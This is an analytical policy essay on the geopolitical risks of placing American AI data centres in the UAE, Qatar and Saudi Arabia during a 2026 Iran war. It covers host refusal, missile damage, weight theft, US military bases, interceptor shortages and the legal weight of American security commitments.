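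Cutting undersea cables would isolate a site while leaving it intact. In 2024, breaks in four Red Sea cables affected about 25% of the internet traffic linking the Middle East, Europe and Asia. Some blamed the Houthis, who denied it, and CSIS notes that dragging anchors can also damage cables. A cluster training a model could probably run for a while with a poor connection if its data were already on site, but one answering questions from users in Europe would immediately lose most of its usefulness.

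A war can also discourage companies from building new compute by delaying construction and raising its costs. Before the fighting, a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months from approval to operation in the UAE and 24 in the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate. That is a small advantage to weigh against the risk of missile strikes. They then modelled a six-month delay with 10% higher non-IT construction costs and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year, which pushed Emirati returns 1.7% below American ones. With a one-year delay and twice the extra costs, the gap grew to 7.8%. They call these estimates highly uncertain, but the war has already lasted more than nine months, so the six-month case may be too optimistic.

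### Leakage to a rival

Leakage could happen if a Chinese company rented computing power through a middleman, a smuggler took chips out of the building, or a spy copied the model weights or the research methods behind them. The owner might not notice any of these, since its own machines would keep running.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that theft could matter more than the loss of any number of chips. In the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines China stealing the weights of an AI system that can do AI research, just as such systems begin to improve one another. China could put the stolen system to work at once, and any American lead would vanish. He also argues that stolen research methods could be worth as much to China as a cluster ten times larger.

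If he is right, putting frontier models in Gulf data centres is hard to justify. He recommends security measures including data centres with no outside network connection, guarded like the most secure military bases and staffed by people with security clearances. He wants these measures for clusters that run finished models as well as those that train them, and thinks companies could achieve them only with their government's help. American agencies can vet guards in Texas, but at Stargate UAE they would have to do so in a building that belongs to a company controlled by another country's national security adviser.

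In the same essay, Aschenbrenner also thought security at American AI companies was so poor that Chinese spies could learn their secrets at parties in San Francisco. If that is still true, keeping the clusters at home protects less than it seems to, because spies can steal from the companies' American offices instead. But even if a company secured those offices later, any clusters it had built abroad would still have a foreign landlord.

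Another reply is that owners could design the sites so that they don't have to trust the host. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* argues that the Gulf states could have data centres, profits and some compute for local use without any meaningful control, if they accepted the necessary arrangements. The Emirati and Saudi agreements differ significantly in how much control Americans keep, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*. Owners could also keep their most sensitive work at home. Brookings thinks the useful question is which assets and workloads belong in which country, and it counts running models for research among the sensitive uses. An owner might, for example, serve ordinary customers from Abu Dhabi and keep its unreleased models in the United States. A thief could then steal less, but in a takeoff the owner could not use its Gulf chips for the most important research.

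Supporters of the Gulf sites also argue that the US would lose influence by refusing to build them. The Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* argues that data centres with American chips and security rules would spread American standards across the Middle East, South Asia and parts of Africa, and offer an alternative to Chinese technology. This may be right about influence, but it does not answer Aschenbrenner's concern about theft, because model weights could still be stolen from a host that adopts American standards. The related claim that China would otherwise supply the chips looks weak, given how few it makes.

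### Cutoff by Washington

To stop chips that are already installed, Washington would have to order the American companies that run them to leave, which the companies could do within hours. If the host's company owns the chips, the host might then control them.

An American government might restrict compute hosted in the Gulf because it feared that a rival was about to steal a model, wanted to punish the host for its dealings with Beijing, or came under pressure to bring the work home. Domestic politics could be enough. In 2025 Just Security described officials who distrusted the Gulf deals and might slow down licences, add conditions or reopen whole agreements.

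Steps that make a cutoff less likely can make leakage more likely. In July 2026 Just Security warned that the new rule for the UAE removed licence conditions that had limited Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres, and left the American government with less information and legal authority there. For four months the UAE had more dependable access to chips under weaker supervision. The November rule then restored a limit on remote access by Chinese companies, so the warning is now partly out of date.

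### Putting the risks together

A simple formula combines refusal, destruction and cutoff:

usable share = (1 − chance of refusal) × (1 − chance of destruction) × (1 − chance of US cutoff).

Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE's first phase will have 253,000 H100-equivalents. If the three chances of loss in a crisis were 10%, 20% and 5%, which are invented figures, the average usable share over many such crises would be 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 68%, which is about 173,000 H100-equivalents. In any single crisis, the owner would more likely have nearly all of the chips or none of them.

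Multiplying the chances this way assumes they are independent, and they are not. A host under attack has more reasons to refuse. It may need the electricity for hospitals and desalination plants, its foreign engineers may be leaving, and the attacker may offer to stop if the Americans go. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack has a 40% chance and the other chances depend on it as follows.

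| Case | Refusal | Destruction | US cutoff | Usable share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2% | 0% | 5% | 93% | 236,000 |
| Attack | 22% | 50% | 5% | 37% | 94,000 |

Averaged over both cases, the chance of refusal is still 10% and the chance of destruction is still 20%. The average usable compute rises slightly, to about 179,000 H100-equivalents, because the losses now overlap and a host cannot withhold a site that a missile has already destroyed. But the owner can use little more than a third of its compute during an attack, compared with nearly all of it otherwise. A planner who combined the risk of attack with the host's peacetime record of cooperation would expect too much compute.

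An attack on a loyal host might make Washington less likely to cut it off, since Washington eased its export rules for the UAE partly because of Emirati help in the war. A host's refusal to help would probably make a cutoff more likely.

The expected loss also depends on how long each outage lasts. A 10% chance of a four-week refusal means an expected loss of 0.4 weeks of compute, while a 5% chance of destruction that takes a year to repair means an expected loss of 2.6 weeks. If a takeoff lasted only 20 weeks, the second figure would fall to one week, because repairs after that would come too late to matter.

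Lost compute does not measure leakage, because the owner can keep every chip and still lose its lead. Weeks of lead lost would measure both outages and leakage. By the earlier formula, losing a quarter of its compute for four weeks sets an owner back one week. If a rival that is 26 weeks behind steals the weights, the owner could lose up to 26 weeks of lead. At that limit, a 4% chance of theft would carry about the same expected loss as the certain outage. The loss would be smaller if the thief had too few chips to run many copies of the stolen model. The chance of theft is also much harder to estimate than that of an outage, because an owner notices an outage within minutes but might learn of a theft only when the rival's models suddenly improved.

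## American military bases in the three states

An American company cannot defend its own data centre against missiles, so it relies on the host's air defences and on American forces, which have a main air base in each of the three states. Such a base might bring air defences that also protect a nearby data centre, give Washington leverage over the host, give the host leverage over Washington, or give Iran a reason to attack the area. Nine months of war have produced evidence on all four possibilities.

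### Al Udeid, Al Dhafra and Prince Sultan

US Central Command normally stations about 40,000 troops at almost 20 sites between Jordan and Oman, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon weighing smaller U.S. military presence in Gulf once Iran war ends* (2026). The largest site is Al Udeid, outside Doha, where about 10,000 American troops worked before the war. It is Central Command's forward headquarters and houses the operations centre that controls American air activity across the Middle East.

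Qatar paid for most of Al Udeid. It spent over $1 billion on construction in the 1990s and has spent more than $8 billion since 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Qatar* (2025). Congress approved about $457 million for military construction in Qatar between 2003 and 2011. Pittman's *Strengthening partnerships, modernizing AUAB* described more than 170 further projects, worth $10 billion, that Qatar planned to fund from early 2026 to 2040, but the war began in the first quarter of that programme.

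The American and Emirati air forces share Al Dhafra, south of the city of Abu Dhabi. The Americans use it for reconnaissance, early-warning and refuelling aircraft. Millennium Post's *From Qatar to UAE* lists ten American squadrons there. It gives troop numbers for the other two bases but not for Al Dhafra.

Prince Sultan, about 60 kilometres south of Riyadh, housed most of the roughly 2,300 American troops in Saudi Arabia, along with Patriot missile defences and THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles higher up and farther away. The United States ran its regional air operations from the base until 2003, when it moved them to Al Udeid. It has since reactivated Prince Sultan, mainly for air and missile defence (Responsible Statecraft, *How massive US footprint in the Gulf became a bullseye overnight*, 2026). Much less is publicly documented about who paid for what at Al Dhafra and Prince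 Sultan than at Al Udeid.

Washington traditionally keeps the agreements that govern its use of such bases secret, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Arab Gulf States, the Iran Conflict, and U.S. Relations* (2026). In the best-known case, the United States and Qatar first signed an agreement in 1992 and a ten-year version in 2013. Unnamed American officials told CNN in January 2024 that the two governments had renewed it for another ten years. It covers access, logistics, exercises and training, according to the NESA Center's *The State of US Qatari Relations* (2025). An AI company choosing a site cannot read these agreements to check whether American forces need the host's permission for each mission, or whether they have any duty to defend something outside the base.

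### What Iran hit

American aircraft struck Iran's nuclear sites on 21 June 2025, and two days later Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid. John Calabrese notes in *U.S. Bases in the Gulf Have Lost Their Sanctuary*, published by the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, that Iran signalled the attack in advance and the defenders intercepted most of the missiles. At the time, the attack could be seen as a gesture that let Iran retaliate without starting a larger war.

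Some personnel left Al Udeid in January 2026, and Central Command emptied many of its bases before the first strikes because it thought them too exposed. Thousands of troops moved into hotels and civilian offices, and Tehran accused Washington of using the Gulf states as "human shields", according to Okezone's *Militer AS Tarik Pasukan dari Pangkalan Timur Tengah, Persiapan Serang Iran?* (2026).

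Iranian forces hit a runway at Al Udeid, according to an American Enterprise Institute assessment relayed in Reader Supported News' *Trump Administration Downplays Damage Iran War Caused to US Military Bases*. The institute's high estimate of the war's cost included replacing a radar there, according to Axios' *Iran war costs grow as key U.S. systems are knocked out* (2026). The strikes also damaged fuel storage, clinics, hangars, barracks and warehouses at two Emirati sites, Al Dhafra and Al Ruwais, according to a digest of press reports by Political Bytes (2026).

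The most valuable aircraft the Americans lost on the ground was in Saudi Arabia. An Iranian strike on an air base there destroyed an E-3 Sentry, a radar plane that tracks aircraft over long distances, The Jerusalem Post reported. The base was probably Prince Sultan, the main American base in the kingdom. Iranian munitions also hit five refuelling tankers on the ground in Saudi Arabia, according to The Times of Israel's *US military says Iran war led to munitions shortfall*. Photographs taken after the April ceasefire showed flattened trailers and a severed radar installation at Prince Sultan.

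The Pentagon's inspector general published the first official accounting in September. Iran had damaged or destroyed hundreds of buildings at American bases in eight countries, including all three hosts, according to Military Times' *Iranian strikes damaged hundreds of US military buildings, dozens of aircraft* (2026). The inspector general listed eleven Americans killed in action in Kuwait, Iraq, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. None of them died in Qatar or the UAE, probably in part because of the early evacuations.

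Arab News reports that the Pentagon has put the cost of repairing the bases at $5 billion or more, and that one source told The Wall Street Journal it could reach $15 billion. The Pentagon left these repairs out of its estimate of the war's cost because it had not decided what forces it would keep in the region, how it would rebuild, or what share its partners would pay. The three states may therefore be asked to pay for repairs to bases that the United States no longer wants to fully staff.

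### Air defence and the interceptor shortage

Iran fired more than 6,700 drones and missiles at the six Arab Gulf monarchies between 28 February and 17 May, and the defenders stopped the vast majority of those aimed at cities and key infrastructure. American officers credit the links now joining American and Gulf air-defence networks. A radar in one country can warn a battery in another, so an American presence helps even when the host fires the interceptor. When Washington cut its troops at several bases in October, it kept the air-defence and security staff, according to Okezone, so a base can apparently lose most of its people and still help defend the area.

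How well the bases' air defences protect a data centre depends on its location. A Patriot battery can stop ballistic missiles only within a few tens of kilometres. Batteries at Al Dhafra and Al Udeid could plausibly cover sites around Abu Dhabi and Doha. Prince Sultan is more than a thousand kilometres from the Oxagon campus on the Red Sea, so its batteries cannot protect that site.

The host countries also do much of their own air defense. Emirati forces fired at most of the weapons launched at the UAE, with help from an Iron Dome battery that Israeli soldiers operated there.

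Interceptors are in short supply. By August, American forces had fired about 1,700 Patriot, 200 THAAD and 150 Standard interceptors, according to a press report cited in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimated in September that the United States had used between half and two-thirds of its stock of certain interceptors and would need at least five years to replace some of them. In July, CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* put the remaining stock at under 1,000 Patriots and about 250 THAADs.

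By a rough calculation, the 1,250 or so interceptors that CSIS counted might last about 16 days of heavy fighting. By mid-May, Central Command had counted more than 1,500 ballistic missiles intercepted by American and partner forces. If most of these came during the 38 days of heaviest fighting, the defenders stopped about 40 a day. Firing two interceptors at each would use 80 a day. Partner stocks would make the supply last longer, because Gulf and Israeli batteries fired many of the interceptors. But Washington would have to keep some of its own interceptors in Asia.

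The depleted stock of Patriot interceptors matters most for a takeoff-era crisis, which would probably involve China. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, has warned that rebuilding the stock could complicate American commitments in the western Pacific, according to AGSI. In a confrontation over Taiwan, American commanders in the Pacific would want the same Patriots that defend Abu Dhabi. American air defence has worked well in this war, but compute owners should expect much less of it in a crisis that spans the Gulf and the western Pacific before the early 2030s.

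### Who has leverage over whom

The Gulf governments have relied on American forces for decades, and replacing them with their own weapons or other partners could take months to years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That dependence gives Washington leverage, most of which would remain without large bases. Allison Minor, who covered the Arabian Peninsula at the National Security Council during Trump's first term, told the newspaper that arms sales and intelligence sharing could continue with fewer troops. In March and May the administration used emergency powers to speed up more than $30 billion in sales of munitions and air-defence equipment to Israel, Jordan, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE. A host waiting for Patriot missiles has a reason to protect American property even if no American troops are based there.

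Both kinds of leverage are weakening. The shortage forces Washington to choose between refilling its own stocks and filling its customers' orders, and late deliveries may lead customers to cancel. The three hosts have begun to look for other suppliers, and each signed a defence agreement with Ukraine in March. The Pentagon is also considering withdrawing troops from the Gulf to protect them, and a ruler who expects the troops to leave whatever he does has little reason to make concessions to keep them.

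The hosts have leverage because they can refuse the use of their bases and airspace. Before the war, some Gulf governments denied American aircraft the use of their airspace for attacks on Iran, and Saudi Arabia has also refused the use of its bases. Frank McKenzie, a retired general who once led Central Command, wants to move forces to Israel partly because he expects fewer such restrictions there. Elliott Abrams, who supervised Middle East policy in George W. Bush's White House, shares this concern, warning in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Rising U.S. Casualties in the Iran War Should Force a Rethink* that a government asked to host a new base might demand policy concessions in return.

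Of the three states, Qatar has probably gained the most from hosting American forces. The *Joint Statement on the Seventh Qatar-United States Strategic Dialogue*, published by Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the upgrades at Al Udeid in the same passage as Trump's executive order of September 2025 assuring Qatar's security. No published agreement exchanges the upgrades for the assurance, but a government that has spent more than $8 billion on an American headquarters presumably expects something in return.

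An AI company may be safer in a country that hosts an American air base, because the host could use the base as leverage instead of the data centre. Grounding American aircraft would get the president's attention within hours, and it would alarm foreign investors much less than cutting power to a data centre. If the aircraft leave, the data centre could become the most valuable American asset in the country and the easiest one to threaten. This argument is speculative, because no Gulf government has yet made a threat of this kind. A host angry enough to close its runways might also be angry enough to cut the data centre's power.

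### Whether bases draw fire

In *How massive US footprint in the Gulf became a bullseye overnight*, Sahar Khan argues that American bases have made the Gulf states more vulnerable instead of protecting them. The June 2025 attack closely fits her argument, since Iran was retaliating for American bombing and fired at Qatar because the American base was there.

The size of the American garrisons explains Iran's choice of targets in 2026 less well. Qatar and Kuwait host more American troops than the UAE, but nearly half of the attacks on the Gulf states up to 17 May were aimed at the UAE. Iran also fired at Oman, which has only a small American presence, and attacked refineries, gas plants and desalination plants. Reuters documented at least 135 attacks on 84 critical infrastructure sites, according to AGSI. The UAE's ties to Israel, its prominence as a business centre and its proximity to Iran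 probably mattered as much as Al Dhafra. Closing the base might have spared the UAE some attacks, but it would hardly have kept the country out of the war.

Within a country, the distance from a base seems to matter more. Iranian attacks on the American naval base in Bahrain also affected nearby homes, energy infrastructure and data centres, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Fakti.bg. Missiles aimed at a base can miss, and debris from interceptions can land nearby, so an owner would want a site far enough away to avoid both but close enough for the base's air defence batteries to cover it. Patriot's short range leaves only a narrow band that meets both conditions.

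Emptying the bases complicates this further. A person familiar with the changes told the Post, "Iran thinks we are in the traditional places. And we are not." If Iran keeps firing at empty barracks, everyone else is safer. But it may find out where the troops went, and in February many of them moved into ordinary buildings in cities. A data centre's owner can't know whether the office tower next door will house an American headquarters in the next round of fighting.

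### Staying, dispersing or leaving

David Petraeus, a former head of both Central Command and the CIA, said in September that the American bases in the region were "no longer viable". Others who share his concern disagree about where the forces should go.

Abrams thinks the Gulf bases are a relic of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, when the enemy had no missiles that could reach the bases. Al Udeid is about 270 kilometres from Iran. He would spread new bases over several places farther west, and mentions western Saudi Arabia and Egypt. Neither has Israel's air defences, and both would probably limit what American aircraft could do. Jonathan Ruhe of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America favours Israel, particularly Ovda air base in the south. Some administration officials resist this because they worry about Israeli spying.

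Kristian Alexander, a Gulf security researcher, argued in a Stimson Center study that the United States should keep its key hubs and add smaller facilities and rotating units around them. In June, the Washington Examiner's *Will the US reevaluate its Middle East bases after the Iran war?* reported that Joseph Votel, another former head of Central Command, also thinks American interests in the Gulf may still require troops on regional bases.

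The proposal that goes furthest comes from Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint. According to Arab News, she proposes closing the American bases in all three host states, as well as in Bahrain and Kuwait, while keeping the right to return. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a Defense Priorities proposal that would instead move forces from the UAE, Jordan and Bahrain to safer places such as Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. Both versions would take American forces out of the UAE, but the first would close the bases in Saudi Arabia and the second would send more forces there.

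Moving west offers only limited protection. Iran has killed American troops in Jordan, which is much farther away than Qatar, and has hit targets in Israel. Abrams concedes that distance would mostly give people more time to reach shelter. A data centre cannot be moved to shelter, so a longer warning would help soldiers and aircraft much more than chips.

On 21 October, NBC News reported that the United States was reducing its troops in Qatar, Kuwait and Jordan, much as it had before the February attack. A Central Command spokesman said that the command regularly repositions forces. By late November, most American combat aircraft and air defences in the Middle East were in Israel and Jordan, according to Report.az's *US forces in Persian Gulf may be redeployed to bases in Israel* (2026), which also relays the Washington Post's reporting. The Post also reported that the Pentagon was considering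 sending more forces from the Gulf to Israel and Jordan. Its August report had named the Saudi Red Sea coast as a third possible destination. As of 28 November, Washington had not announced a final decision or a date for one.

Qatar has the most to lose from a withdrawal. Al Udeid is the main reason for American interest in the country, and none of the proposals to move west would put a new base on its territory. Rebuilding Al Udeid would preserve that interest, probably at Qatari expense, but would leave the country exposed to another attack like the one in June 2025. Under Alexander's plan, Al Udeid would probably remain a hub with fewer people. If the Americans left altogether, Qatar would depend more on the data centres that American companies may build there under the November chip agreement. It would have a strong reason to treat those companies well, but fewer American air-defence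 batteries to protect them.

Of the three states, the UAE would probably change its behaviour least if American forces left. It has spent heavily on its own air defences, it has Israeli help, and it responded to Iranian attacks by moving closer to Washington. An American departure from Al Dhafra would mainly make attacks more likely to get through, since Iran has shown it will strike the UAE for reasons that have little to do with the base. Keeping a few air defence batteries and their radar crews there would matter much more to Stargate UAE than keeping the squadrons.

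In Saudi Arabia the effect depends on the site. A rebuilt Prince Sultan would help protect Riyadh, but a new base on the Red Sea could bring American air defence to Oxagon for the first time. It could also make that coast a more attractive target for Iran and the Houthis, and it would give the Saudi government something new to bargain over. But the base could easily take longer to build than Oxagon's first phase, so the earliest machines at Oxagon would probably have to rely on Saudi batteries.

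## Ally status and security promises

The United States has formally designated all three governments as allies or partners. In late 2025 it also gave Qatar and Saudi Arabia stronger security promises, months before Iran attacked them. An AI company choosing a host might take these commitments as a sign of how dependable each government is.

### What major non-NATO ally status gives

A major non-NATO ally is a country outside NATO that the president has designated as such under American law. The president must notify Congress at least 30 days before granting or ending the status, but Congress does not have to vote. Six countries, including Israel, Egypt and Japan, received it automatically when the law took effect in 1996.

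The benefits of ally status are mostly military. An ally can obtain surplus American equipment and take part in joint research and training, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *USA designates Saudi Arabia as a Major Non-NATO Ally*. Its companies can bid to service American weapons outside the United States, according to Militarnyi's *Saudi Arabia Becomes the 20th Major Non-NATO Ally of the United States*. The status also simplifies some arms export rules, particularly for space companies, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The United States may store reserve munitions on an ally's territory outside American bases. This could in theory put interceptors closer to a data centre, but the United States has few to spare.

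Some advantages of major non-NATO ally status may not extend to the Gulf. The US surplus-arms law (available on govinfo) gives delivery priority to NATO members and major non-NATO allies on NATO's southern and southeastern flank, among others, and that description fits Egypt better than Qatar.

Ally status does not oblige the United States to defend the ally, and it places no obligations on the ally. The provision requires only that the president give Congress 30 days' notice before granting or withdrawing the status. Qatar could therefore cut power to an American data centre without breaching any term of its status. The president could withdraw the status in response, but Qatar would lose only some military privileges, and it would keep those until the notice period ended.

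Washington has been slow to withdraw major non-NATO ally status. Afghanistan kept it until September 2022, more than a year after the Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021. Pakistan has held it since 2004, including the years when Osama bin Laden was hiding there.

### Where each state stands

President Biden designated Qatar on 10 March 2022, the year after it had helped the United States evacuate people from Afghanistan.

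Saudi Arabia's designation is much newer. At a White House dinner on 18 November 2025, Trump said he would formally designate the kingdom, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls Saudi Arabia a Major Non-NATO Ally in Boost to MBS* (2025). He signed the designation on 13 January 2026. The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination on Designation of the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026) designates the kingdom in a single sentence and sets no conditions. Saudi Arabia had held the status for about six weeks when the war with Iran began.

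Biden named the UAE a Major Defense Partner on 23 September 2024, a title it shares only with India, but it is not a major non-NATO ally. In the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2024), he also affirmed an American commitment to the UAE's security and territorial defence, and to helping it obtain the weapons it needs. The two presidents reaffirmed a 2017 defence cooperation agreement. The statement is a declaration of policy, and it does not specify what the United States would do if the UAE were attacked.

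The Emiratis have nevertheless used their status as a Major Defense Partner to seek American chips. When they lobbied the White House for easier access after the Iran war began, they pointed out that India had received better trade treatment after gaining the same status in 2016, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. In July, their ambassador was still stressing that only one other country held it (Al Otaiba, 2026, in *UAE Welcomes US Decision to Advance Export Control Designation*).

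### The strike on Doha and the order on Qatar's security

On 9 September 2025, Israeli forces attacked Hamas leaders in Doha. The attack killed five Hamas members and a Qatari security officer, according to JURIST's *Trump announces formal US commitment to Qatar*. Qatar hosted the largest American base in the region, and both Qatar and Israel were major non-NATO allies of the United States. The White House called the attack an "unfortunate incident" and said Trump had assured Qatar's leaders that it would not happen again.

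Twenty days later, Trump signed an executive order, *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (Federal Register, 2025), which directs his administration to regard any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to US peace and security. The United States must respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones if necessary. The Secretary of War must also maintain joint contingency plans with Qatar. No Arab country had previously received such an explicit guarantee, according to CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift*.

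The order is broad enough to cover a missile strike on an American data centre in Qatar, since the strike would also hit Qatari territory. A cyberattack, or damage to an undersea cable far from the Qatari coast, would be harder to describe as an armed attack on Qatar. The order covers only attacks from outside, so it does not apply to anything the Qatari government might do to a data centre.

The Qatar order is much less definite about the American response than about what would trigger it. The president decides which measures are appropriate, and could meet the order's terms with sanctions or diplomacy. The order would apply if Israel struck Doha again, but it is very hard to imagine an American president using force against Israel. NATO's founding treaty also lets each member choose how to respond to an attack on another, but the Senate approved that treaty, whereas Trump or a successor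 could revoke the Qatar order with a signature and without telling Congress first. The order's closing provisions also prevent anyone from enforcing it in court. Two days after Trump signed it, Gambrell (2025) wrote in *Trump signs order vowing to defend Qatar* that it was unclear what weight the pledge would carry. Qatar's government called it an important step in the defence partnership.

The order lists Qatar's mediation among the reasons for the guarantee and directs the State Department to keep using Qatar as a mediator. Washington was therefore rewarding Qatar partly for its ability to talk to America's enemies, but a company that keeps its model weights in Doha might see those contacts as a risk.

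### The US-Saudi defence agreement

On the day Trump announced Saudi Arabia's ally status, he and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman signed a Strategic Defense Agreement. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025), the agreement makes it easier for American arms companies to work in the kingdom, secures Saudi money to offset American costs, and affirms that Riyadh sees the United States as its "primary strategic partner". Breaking Defense reported in *F-35, tank sales part of new US-Saudi Strategic Defense Agreement* (2025) that Trump also approved the sale of F-35 fighters and nearly 300 tanks.

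Analysts disagreed about what the United States had promised Saudi Arabia. The Soufan Center's *Saudi De-Facto Leader MBS Visit Cements Strategic Ties to Washington* (2025) described an American agreement to defend the country against threats. The Council on Foreign Relations emphasised wider access for American forces and formal Saudi contributions to their costs. The White House's summary mentions stronger deterrence but does not specify what kind of attack would trigger an American response. The narrower reading is safer, since an administration that had accepted a duty to defend Saudi Arabia would probably have announced it.

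Because the Senate has not voted on the agreement, it is not a treaty, and a later president could abandon it after giving whatever notice its terms require. The Saudis therefore did not get the lasting commitment they wanted.

Unlike the ally status and the Qatar order, the Saudi agreement places obligations on the host. But those obligations concern troops and money, and even on troops, Saudi Arabia has since refused to let the Americans use its bases. The term "primary" partner also leaves room for others, including China.

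| Promise | Legal form | What triggers it | What Washington must then do | How a president can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major non-NATO ally status: Qatar (2022), Saudi Arabia (2026) | Designation under a statute | Nothing | Nothing | 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Major Defense Partner: UAE (2024) | Joint statement | Nothing | Nothing specific | At any time |
| Order on Qatar's security (2025) | Executive order | Armed attack on territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure | Take "all lawful and appropriate measures" | New order, at any time |
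| US-Saudi defence agreement (2025) | Agreement without a Senate vote | No trigger in the White House summary | No duty to defend in the summary | Withdrawal, on whatever notice it requires |

### What the promises delivered

The Qatar order was five months old and the Saudi agreement a little over three when Iran began firing at the Gulf states. Neither deterred Iran, but this doesn't show that they were worthless, because Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli attack. A guarantee can discourage an enemy from starting a war, but it is much less effective after the guarantor has started one.

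The war also did not show whether the order would make the United States respond to an attack on Qatar. Iranian missile strikes on Al Udeid and the gas complex at Ras Laffan met the order's trigger several times, but American aircraft were already bombing Iran, so nobody can tell which of their later strikes, if any, were because of the order. The order also commits Washington to restoring peace and stability, which it has not done in nine months.

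Arms deliveries did not follow the titles closely either. In January, a month before the war, the State Department approved a possible $9 billion sale of 730 Patriot interceptors to Saudi Arabia, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026). At two interceptors per incoming missile, these would stop at most 365. The UAE's $8 billion purchase of air defences was fast-tracked in March, according to The National's *Trust sits at the heart of the UAE-US bilateral relationship* (2026). Qatar also received emergency approvals in the spring. Saudi Arabia did not, although it may have needed them less after the January approval. Its F-35 deal was still "proposed" in September, ten months after the White House announced it, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia welcomes proposed F-35 fighter jets deal as regional tensions rise* (2026).

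The UAE has the lowest formal standing of the three states but received the largest reward of the war. Emirati aircraft carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran, Hindustan Times reports, and an American official told the paper that this had convinced the White House the UAE was a reliable ally. In July the Commerce Department moved the country into its favoured export group. Besides benefiting G42 and American companies, the change lets Emirati government agencies import advanced AI chips without a licence, under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The agencies and the approved American companies also have easier access to some military and security equipment, such as thermal cameras for guarding data centres. Neither Saudi Arabia nor Qatar received comparable treatment under that rule, although both are major non-NATO allies.

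Other things may have helped the UAE. The Commerce Department's announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), cites the country's Major Defense Partner title alongside the war. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, gives much of the credit to Emirati controls on technology, including a system for tracking American chips that G42 agreed to in February. A less flattering explanation is that four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, and others agreed to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for a 49% stake. Democrats call this a major conflict of interest, which the White House denies.

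If the investment influenced the decision to grant the new export status, that status depends partly on who is president. The Commerce Department issued the rule without public comment and could reverse it the same way.

### The search for other protectors

Gulf governments were already looking for more protection before Iran attacked them. On 17 September 2025, eight days after the strike on Doha, Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan. According to the joint statement, "any aggression against either country shall be considered an aggression against both" (Coote, 2025, *Saudi Arabia and Pakistan sign mutual defense pact*). That wording is firmer than any commitment Saudi Arabia has publicly obtained from Washington.

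After Iran attacked Saudi Arabia, Pakistan's most visible role in the war was as a mediator. By August it had also deployed about 8,000 troops to help defend the kingdom, with fighter jets, drones and an air-defence system, according to Shafaq News' *Mecca Defense Agreement unites Saudi, Turkiye and Pakistan* (2026). So the pact may have brought real military help, but Pakistan kept talking to Iran while providing it.

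Turkey joined Saudi Arabia and Pakistan on 7 August in the Mecca Joint Defense Agreement, under which an armed attack on one counts as an attack on all three. The joint statement did not specify what each country would have to do in response, according to Shafaq News. Turkish officials said the agreement complemented Turkey's NATO membership and was open to other countries in the region (Kirikcioglu (2026), in *Türkiye, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan sign joint defense agreement at Mecca summit*). Houthi attacks have put the agreement under pressure from the start. The Houthis had been attacking Saudi ports, airports and oil facilities daily since July, according to an Al Jazeera report relayed in Fakti.bg's *Saudi Arabia and Qatar Sign Defense Agreement*. Pakistan sent more troops to Saudi Arabia on 28 November.

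Two days later, in Riyadh, the Saudi and Qatari defence ministers signed their own agreement. Gulf News' *Saudi Arabia, Qatar sign defence cooperation agreement* dates the signing to Monday 30 November, and Outlook India's *What Does Saudi Arabia's New Defence Pact With Qatar Signal* to Tuesday, when Qatar announced it. Public descriptions give only general aims, such as closer coordination and support for regional security. According to The National's *Qatar and Saudi Arabia sign defence co-operation agreement* (2026), neither government has disclosed the provisions or said whether they cover intelligence-sharing, training, exercises or arms purchases. Neither has announced a clause requiring one to defend the other, so the agreement is mostly evidence of better relations between two governments that had no diplomatic ties from 2017 to 2021.

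Outlook India reports that Qatar has a mutual defence pact with Turkey and that Saudi Arabia has made an agreement with Kuwait. The UAE is not a party to either and has stayed closer to the United States and Israel.

A host's security ties with countries other than the United States have both benefits and drawbacks for an American company. Pakistani or Turkish air defences might help protect a Saudi data centre when American interceptors are short. But a host with other protectors has less to fear from an American withdrawal. This effect is probably small so far, since Saudi Arabia still depends on American Patriots and early-warning systems. Pakistan also imports most of its weapons from China, so data centre owners would want to know which equipment its troops operate near their chips.

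### Whether formal rank predicts conduct

The UAE did the most for Washington in the war, although it is the only one of the three that is not a major non-NATO ally. This is weak evidence that ally status is a poor guide to conduct, because with only three countries, the one with the lowest status would be the most helpful a third of the time by chance.

A better reason to discount titles is that Washington grants them as rewards for past help or as part of larger bargains. Qatar received its title after helping with the Afghan evacuation, and Saudi Arabia received its title during a visit at which the crown prince pledged to invest up to $1 trillion in the United States. The Soufan Center questioned whether he would reach that figure. The title reflects what Washington valued at the time, and the host does not have to do anything further to keep it.

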